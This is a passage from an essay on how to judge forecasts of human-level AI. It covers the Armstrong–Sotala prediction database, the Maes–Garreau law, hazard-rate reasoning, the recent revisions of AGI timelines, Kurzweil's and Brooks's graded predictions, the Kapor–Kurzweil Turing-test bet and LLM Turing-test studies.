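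A date range is stricter because the event can come too early or too late. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites Good's 1970 forecast of an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years. Arrival before 1983 or after 2003 would count against the forecast, and no such machine had arrived by 2004. It is unclear how badly the forecast missed, though, because ten years could be the outer limit of what Good thought possible or just the size of a typical error.

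A median year is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening, and it does not rule out any outcome. Suppose two people both give 2045 for human-level AI. One is nearly sure it will come between 2035 and 2060, while the other thinks it could come next year or never. If it has not come by 2070, only the first has forecast badly, but nobody could tell that from their medians.

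A full probability distribution removes the ambiguity. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg gave AGI a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail on the late side) with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025, assuming no nuclear war or similar upheaval. Counted from the end of 2011, when Legg wrote, those two numbers together imply about a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2021, an even chance by 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2036. The chance of arrival after 2050 is only about 0.6 per cent, so reaching 2050 without AGI would all but refute the forecast. Almost nothing could count against another forecast in the same review, from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or thousands, and added "I don't know".

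### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Most published dates are more like Good's than Legg's, which makes them hard to compare. Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). It held 257 AI predictions made since 1950, but only 95 implied a date for human-level AI. The rest included plans for building it and arguments that it is impossible.

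Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If it gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the middle expert's answer. He left dates for partial or superintelligent AI unchanged, since the list contained few of either kind and roughly equal numbers of each. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the author meant a deadline or a range starting when the prediction was made. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, points out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet treating the second as a range and taking its midpoint could put them fifty years apart.

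The predicted years differed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but the most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This was the forecast in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34 per cent) and in 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed had similar waiting times. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose a date soon enough to make the subject seem worth working on now, but late enough that they will have retired before a failed prediction could embarrass them.

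A third of the predictions is a noticeable cluster, but it hardly supports the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The database also leaves out many early pessimists because they gave no date. Armstrong noted in an earlier write-up, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), that nobody in it before the 1990s predicted a wait of more than fifty years, because people who doubted AI then tended to call it impossible.

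AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, which left 65 entries. Predictions from before and after 2000 still had similar waiting times, but most were made within twenty years of one another, so this is weak evidence that the date recedes. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually hopeful. All gave waits shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a date in public give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. People with exciting views probably have more reason to announce them.

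### The Maes–Garreau law

One theory is that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of mind uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks wrote that the years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

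Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, retold the story in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. He turned it into a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. His evidence was a chart of predicted dates for the singularity, the arrival of superhuman AI. It gave the law modest support, because only half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

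Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version of the law, in which people expect AI to arrive at the very end of their lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is evidence against a cluster of predictions at the end of life. But a date thirty years before the predictor's death also fits Kelly's wording of the law, so the test provides little evidence about his version.

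If hopes of survival were driving the dates, older people should also predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted wait for human-level AI. It adds that the law could still hold for uploading, which, unlike human-level AI, might directly save the predictor's life. The only evidence on uploading is data that Maes collected but did not keep.

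### The column that did not mean "expert"

The best-known result from the 95 predictions came from misreading a spreadsheet. The result was that experts and non-experts give much the same dates, which suggested that expertise adds nothing. Grace (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016) pointed out that the public data have no column showing who is an expert. Eight columns record how each person arrived at the prediction, and one of these, "expert authority", applies to exactly 62 entries.

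The "expert" label apparently covers experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who offered a model or an argument ended up among the "non-experts". Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appear in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

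Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation, using AI Impacts' edited data:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

He left the last pair of figures unlabelled, but they must be the total, because groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions reproduce every percentage in the table, including those in the bottom row. The evidence is thin, since the 13 per cent for "others" is one prediction out of eight. The first column uses a wider band than the original 16 to 25 years, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier 34 per cent.

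Different groups seem to predict different dates. For predictions since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AGI researchers may know something the others don't, or perhaps only optimists choose to work on AGI. Predictions by AGI researchers and futurists still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead, but the cluster looks weak among other AI researchers. The claim that experts' predictions match those of non-experts is no longer supported.

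In April 2025, Shah and colleagues, almost all of them at Google DeepMind, were still citing a later edition of the paper for the finding that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". They used it to argue for caution about dates. Caution is justified even without that finding, because experts' predictions differ by decades.

### When a receding date is reasonable

Critics often treat a date that keeps moving as proof that the forecaster is making excuses. Sometimes it is simply what the arithmetic requires.

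Suppose that human-level AI, if it has not yet arrived, has a constant 3.5 per cent chance of arriving each year. The chance of getting through twenty years without it is 0.965²⁰, or about 0.49, so the median arrival date is about twenty years away. If twenty years pass without it, the median is still about twenty years away, because the yearly chance has not changed. Somebody who believed this could have said "about twenty years" in 1960, 1980, 2000 and 2020 without contradiction. The belief does become harder to defend, because it gives sixty years without human-level AI a chance of only 0.965⁶⁰, about 1 in 8.

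Nobody knows the true hazard rate of human-level AI, however, and a forecaster who is unsure of it should learn from the waiting. Let *h* be the rate, and suppose the forecaster thinks that low values are more likely than high ones, with an average of 5 per cent a year. A convenient way to express this is the exponential distribution 20e^(−20*h*). For any particular *h*, the chance of waiting *t* years without the event is e^(−*ht*). Averaging over all possible values of *h* gives the overall chance:

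Chance of no arrival in *t* years = ∫ 20e^(−20*h*) e^(−*ht*) d*h* = 20 / (20 + *t*)

This equals one half when *t* is 20, so the median wait again starts at 20 years. If 20 years pass without the event, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years is 20/(40 + *s*) divided by 20/40. That simplifies to 40/(40 + *s*), which equals one half when *s* is 40. The median wait has therefore doubled to 40 years, and the average estimate of the hazard rate has halved to 2.5 per cent. Someone who named 2000 in 1980 should, with no other evidence, have named 2040 in 2000.

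A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate and still says "twenty years" after two decades of waiting needs a reason, perhaps visible progress, for not predicting a longer wait. Sixty years without the event also favours this forecaster over one who was sure the rate was 3.5 per cent a year. The uncertain forecaster gave such a long wait a chance of 20/80, or 1 in 4, and the other gave it about 1 in 8, so the likelihood ratio is about 2 to 1.

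Missed dates still count against a confident forecast. Someone who gives a technology a 90 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, and repeats that forecast twice as each period ends without it, has assigned a chance of 1 in 1,000 to sixty years without it. A forecast that says only "within twenty years" could mean either 50 or 90 per cent, so it is hard to say how much a missed date should count against the forecaster.

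In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used a more elaborate version of the second calculation to estimate an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Shah and colleagues describe his approach as an "outside view" that ignores how anyone might build AGI. Such an estimate is a sensible starting point for somebody who knows only how long people have been trying, but by design it leaves out everything researchers have learned from the systems they have built.

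### Dates that have come closer

In 1993, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for three decades. To avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The later date was 37 years away when he wrote and is now four years away. Vinge gave no probability and allowed for routes other than AI, such as enhancing human brains, but his prediction can be checked against a fixed date.

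AI researchers have moved their forecasts to earlier dates in successive surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The forecast wait therefore fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years.

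Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' dates for 32 specific achievements moved an average of one year earlier, while their date for all tasks moved thirteen years earlier. Of the 18 achievements that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Respondents seem to move a distant date by a decade more easily than a near one, perhaps because they have less to base a distant date on.

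Forecasts made with other methods have also moved earlier. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra, whose model compares the computing needed to train an AI with estimates for the brain, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, found dates moving earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal. It does, but less so here because the forecasters were all reading one another's work and watching the same new AI models come out.

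The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has moved its dates in both directions. Its researchers moved them later during 2025, and in February 2026 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", which a leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change.

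On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model from August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent.

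A model that gives a probability under 4 per cent to something that happens within three months has done badly, and the group admitted this. The stated reason for the new date makes it easier to assess than one that moves without explanation. But the new date also depends heavily on a single rough estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up by any factor between 1.3 and 3.

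According to *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026* (2026), a LessWrong post, other forecasters have also changed direction, generally moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The post mentions a principle of probability theory that careful reasoners should not be able to predict which way they will revise their views. This principle applies to an average over all possible outcomes, including the arrival of AGI. During a long wait without news, the median date should drift later, as in the calculation with an unknown hazard rate, and then jump earlier when somebody makes real progress.

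Members of a larger panel expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert named 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, named 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by that 80 per cent removes the assumption and gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which would put their median in the late 2050s.

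This complicates comparisons with older forecasts. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Their date seems to have moved thirteen years earlier since then, but part of the change comes from comparing an unconditional date with a conditional one.

The panel may also have been too cautious about the near future. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

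### How much of the spread comes from definitions

These dates range from next year to the next century, and they do not all refer to the same event.

| Forecasters | Made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI on the market outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
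| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, whose organisers randomly divided the participants between the questions. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that fully automating occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the organisers told both groups to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. They mention that people who got the occupations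 question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

How a question is asked can change the forecast, even when the event is the same. Participants asked to name the year by which machines had a 50 per cent chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. A summary such as "experts expect it by 2047" leaves out this difference.

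Definitions do not explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's date and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though. The panel's definition requires less skill, since an AI need only outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90 per cent of the relevant tasks, whereas under the AI Futures Project's definition it must beat the top experts. On skill alone, the panel's date should be earlier. The panel's definition also requires the AI to be on the market, to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and to be considered AGI by most panellists. Those conditions could plausibly add a few years, but hardly twenty.

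The panel answered six months earlier, but that can't explain the whole gap either. In August, before the METR estimate, Kokotajlo already gave a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. The two groups seem to disagree about how quickly AI can take over its own development and what follows if it does. Sarma and colleagues found that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

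## Outcomes worded too loosely to judge, and the case of machine minds

A forecast with a firm deadline still can't be scored if people disagree about whether the event has happened by then. Decision analysts check for this problem with the clairvoyance test. They imagine putting the question to someone who can see the whole future but can't read the forecaster's mind. The wording passes if the clairvoyant can answer at once, without first asking what a word means.

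Loose wording was one of several obstacles Muehlhauser (2019) met when he tried to score old forecasts for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to judge. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong. A 1964 forecast is harder to judge, even for someone who knows everything that happened. It said that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess, and it is unclear whether that makes it a high-IQ machine. It is also unclear whether a program would count if it did well on IQ tests but was useless otherwise, or how many robot services are "many".

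Another prediction from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that whether this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. About two million people had internet access in 1990, so the prediction was right if "wide" means thousands or millions, but wrong if it means billions. The prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is also too vague to judge, since nobody said how often a forecast must be right, or how many days ahead.

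A loosely worded prediction can still be judged if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Simon's claim that machines would be capable of any work "that a man can do" had failed by 1980 on any reading. Clear wording, however, doesn't guarantee that a forecast can be scored. A 1967 forecast that there would be 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 should be easy to check in principle, but the researchers who tried found two sources that disagreed substantially.

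A forecaster who cannot word a prediction precisely can instead name someone to judge later whether it came true. Muehlhauser thinks this would work for almost any forecast, though often at prohibitive cost. The result then depends heavily on who the judge is.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year and that it was unfair to pick out seven. By his count 89 were "entirely correct", 13 were "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years off and 1 was wrong. If the first two groups count as successes, he scored 94 per cent. His complaint about selection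 was reasonable, since seven errors would be an excellent record if the other 101 predictions were right.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie wrote that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". One of his examples is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, hidden in clothing and surroundings, with images written directly to the retina. No reading of this prediction seems to make it both new and correct. It was false if taken literally, and if it meant that phones and other small devices would do much of a computer's work, it was already true in 2005, because the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had come out in 2002.

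Kurzweil's defences of particular predictions depend on small differences in wording. He had written that displays in eyeglasses would project images into the eye. Some such displays existed in 2009, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. He had also written that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages. For this he cited smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009, and conceded that one could quibble about "common". He thus relied on the exact wording of the first prediction but wanted the second read loosely. He told Anissimov that he welcomed accountability, but that reviewers should avoid selection bias and "myopic interpretations" of his words. His objection to Rennie's article began with the word "foolproof", which the magazine later admitted an editor had inserted without Rennie's knowledge.

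For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had nine volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The predictions were split into 172 statements, which each volunteer received in random order and worked through as far as they chose. Volunteers rated each statement true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They accepted anything that had come true by 2011, and had to consider whether the statement would have helped someone in 1999 plan ahead. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, and the nine produced 531 ratings in total. Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that a second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, though its assessment was neither randomised nor blinded.

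Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers rated all of them. Half of the ratings were "false" and only 12 per cent were "true".

| Graded by | Predictions for | Number of statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
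| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Some of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how they counted. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, for a score of 50 per cent. Someone who treats the two parts as one prediction would probably score it zero. Splitting a prediction can also lower the forecaster's score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that is wrong, all four fail.

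More of the gap probably comes from sentences of the form "X is Y". One reader of Armstrong's results noted that these can mean X is always Y, usually Y, sometimes Y, or was Y at least once. The prediction about eyeglass displays is true on the last reading and false on the first two. The reader also suggested that the volunteers may not have known about the newest products, and that Kurzweil may have thought such products were more widespread than they were.

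The ratings for 2019 show which predictions were hard to judge. On the five-point scale used, the standard deviation of a statement's ratings is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if the raters split evenly between the extremes. The average was 0.97. Raters agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Most of these were detailed claims about virtual reality, such as that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. Raters disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". The statement with the best rating was that the human underclass would still be an issue, and a forecaster could have raised their overall score by adding many similar statements.

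The fall from 42 to 24 per cent is a little less dramatic than it looks. Volunteers gave the first set of predictions two extra years to come true, but Armstrong asked the second group to judge the world as it was in 2019. (He had a good reason. The pandemic had just moved most meetings online, which would have made a prediction about remote meetings come true for reasons unrelated to technology.)

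Armstrong and colleagues considered 42 per cent impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead, and judged Kurzweil's assessment of himself very inaccurate. The first judgement is harder to accept than the second, because nobody asked a group of well-informed people in 1999 which of the 172 statements they expected to come true. We therefore cannot know how much better Kurzweil did than they would have.

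### A sceptic who grades himself

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He worded most of them as "no earlier than" a given year, some as "by" a given year, and a few as "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

A "no earlier than" prediction stays correct however late the event happens. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but expects to be able to mark them "not wrong" in the 2030s. His "by" predictions were riskier, and some have failed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he admits that he was too optimistic in expecting a conversational agent with long-term memory of its users' world to be on the market by 2025.

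Brooks has had the most trouble with the word "driverless". He predicted that no major US city would have driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, now runs a service in San Francisco that he says "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as driverless, because remote staff instruct the cars when they get stuck. In 2025 he created a category called "hemming and hawing" for products that resemble what companies promised but work differently. The difference mattered in December 2025, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights. The cars sent requests for human confirmation faster than Waymo's staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

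In August, Brooks (2026) read "driverless" more loosely in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and had meant cars with no human help. He now counts remotely assisted cars, which makes the prediction easier to refute. This concession does not endanger the prediction, since Waymo planned to be in only ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have to reach fifty during 2027. He does not make the same concession for his 2032 forecast, where it might prove him wrong. His best defence of that forecast is its original wording, which requires arbitrary pick-up and drop-off places, whereas Waymo's cars choose where to collect him and rarely drop him at his door.

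Brooks also judged seven forecasts before their dates. This is harmless when the numbers are far apart. He had predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent. Loose wording makes early judgement riskier. Brooks counts as correct his prediction of no "regular paying customer orbital flights" before 2027, although the company Axiom flew passengers to the International Space Station once a year from 2022 to 2025. He excludes these flights because most of the passengers were government astronauts and not rich tourists, but governments are paying customers too, and an unfriendly judge could mark the forecast wrong. Brooks judged one of the seven to be wrong, his prediction that space companies would be flying tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week by the end of 2026.

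Both men deserve credit for putting dates on their predictions, because without dates nobody could argue about whether "common" or "driverless" had been met. Both also resolve some doubtful cases in their own favour, as most people would, which is a good reason for someone else to grade the predictions.

### Behaviour and consciousness

Two of Brooks's predictions concern machine minds. He expects no robot before 2048 that "seems" as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. Dog owners could judge this by living with a robot and reporting how it seems to them. He also expects no robot in his lifetime that has "any real idea about its own existence". Even someone who knew everything a robot would ever do could not judge this prediction without first deciding what counts as a real idea.

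The first prediction is about behaviour, which people can test. The second seems to be at least partly about consciousness, or whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. There is no agreed test for that. People infer that other people are conscious from how they act and what they say, and they have the further reason that other people have the same kind of brain. The inference is weaker for a language model. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about feelings, so it could describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. If the descriptions are about equally likely either way, their likelihood ratio is close to 1 and they support neither view. Claims that machines are conscious are therefore in the same position as claims that they are not. (Whether an upload would be the same person as the original is a similarly hard question.)

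Turing proposed his imitation game partly to avoid this problem. He set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked how well they could play the game.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules:

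1. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, picks three judges and three "human foils", people whom the judges do not know and who compete with the computer.
2. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All four try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories.
3. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
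4. The computer passes if it fools at least two judges and if its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.
5. If a computer passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins. Otherwise Kapor does.

This is the human-judge method with safeguards. Nobody has to define "human-like", because the judges decide, and neither side can choose the judges alone.

The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not state how many the computer has to pass. Even a computer so convincing that the judges rank the four candidates at random would sometimes rank below the people by chance. Counting the possible rankings shows that it would meet the ranking condition in 9 trials out of 16, or 56 per cent. Over three trials, its chance of meeting that condition often enough is 92 per cent if one success is sufficient, and 18 per cent if it needs three. The committee may write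 more detailed rules, and would do well to settle this point before anyone holds a session.

Kurzweil has already declined one chance to claim victory in his bet with Kapor. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled people in five-minute conversations, and news outlets reported that it had passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed nothing because the experiment did not meet the rules of the bet, and Kurzweil agreed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript that showed the program's weaknesses and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have put his chance of winning at 85 per cent (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

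### Language models that people take for humans

Experiments with shorter conversations have already produced results that count as a pass by some standards. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each participant talk for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Participants judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22 per cent of the time. They judged real people to be human 67 per cent of the time, so despite the paper's title, they could tell the difference to some extent. GPT-4 passes if it only has to fool people three times in ten, or half the time, but fails if it has to do as well as a person. In the preprint, Jones and Bergen called this the first robust demonstration of a machine passing such a test. In the published version, they added the words "on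 some interpretations".

The next experiment was closer to Turing's game. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which an interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. In some games the researchers told the model to adopt a persona, meaning a particular kind of human character.

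| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right | At most 70% right, as Turing forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | No |

Two models passed by Turing's own figure even without a persona, so his forecast for about 2000 came true roughly 25 years late. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona significantly more often than they chose the actual person, a far stronger result than he predicted.

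In the final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that three systems reached at least 50 per cent, and they question how well the test measures intelligence. Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make, not by displaying knowledge, and he concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The team also repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond conversation, with 72,191 tests on six tasks, such as captioning images and estimating colours.

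None of this settles the bet, because 15 minutes with a stranger is a much easier test than two hours with a judge chosen by a committee. But it does bear on what Kurzweil would have shown by winning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes a 2005 passage in which he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He was combining a prediction about the test with a theory of what it measures, and the prediction could come true even if the theory is wrong.

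### Has AGI arrived?

The same uncertainty affects claims about AGI. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither defined AGI or gave a test for it, and researchers have no generally accepted test.

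Researchers have many competing ways to judge whether a machine has general intelligence, and they measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and measures how well it works out what to do. The "coffee test", named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed asking whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. A Google DeepMind framework separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them.

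GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the first of these, ARC-AGI-3, with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software. A forecast about such a benchmark therefore needs to specify the software, just as a forecast about the Turing test needs to specify whether the machine gets a persona. The organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Machines seem much further from passing the coffee test. In August, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home. So two people could agree about what existing machines can do and still disagree about whether a forecast of "AGI by 2026" came true.

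### An argument that no performance can refute

The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, from 1980, is about understanding rather than behaviour. Searle imagines a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. He sits in a locked room with the program's instructions on paper, follows them by hand, and passes out the right answers. He knows no Chinese and is alone in the room, so he concludes that nothing there understands Chinese. He argues that a computer running the program follows the same instructions, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

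Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument dispute several steps, including whether intuitions about a man with a rulebook are a good guide to a vast and fast computation. Better AI does not help their case, because Searle grants at the start that the program performs perfectly. People therefore misunderstand the argument if they cite it as a reason to expect machines to fail at some task, or if they think GPT-4.5's success refutes it.

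Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless tried to derive a testable prediction from the intuitions behind the argument. Searle thought that brains produce understanding and that programs alone do not. If faking understanding is harder than having it, then a team using brain-like components should be more likely to build an AI that passes the Turing test than a team writing ordinary software, other things being equal. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Since then, language models running on ordinary digital chips have passed short versions of the test, and no machine made of brain-like components has done so.

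This evidence against the extracted prediction is not very strong. The software team had far more money, so other things were not equal. Defenders might also say that the artificial neural networks inside language models are brain-like, although Searle would have regarded them as programs like any other. The assumption that understanding is hard to fake came from Armstrong and colleagues, so Searle's defenders can give it up and keep his argument. They would then have to accept that a machine's lack of understanding, if Searle is right about it, may not affect what it can do.

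### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

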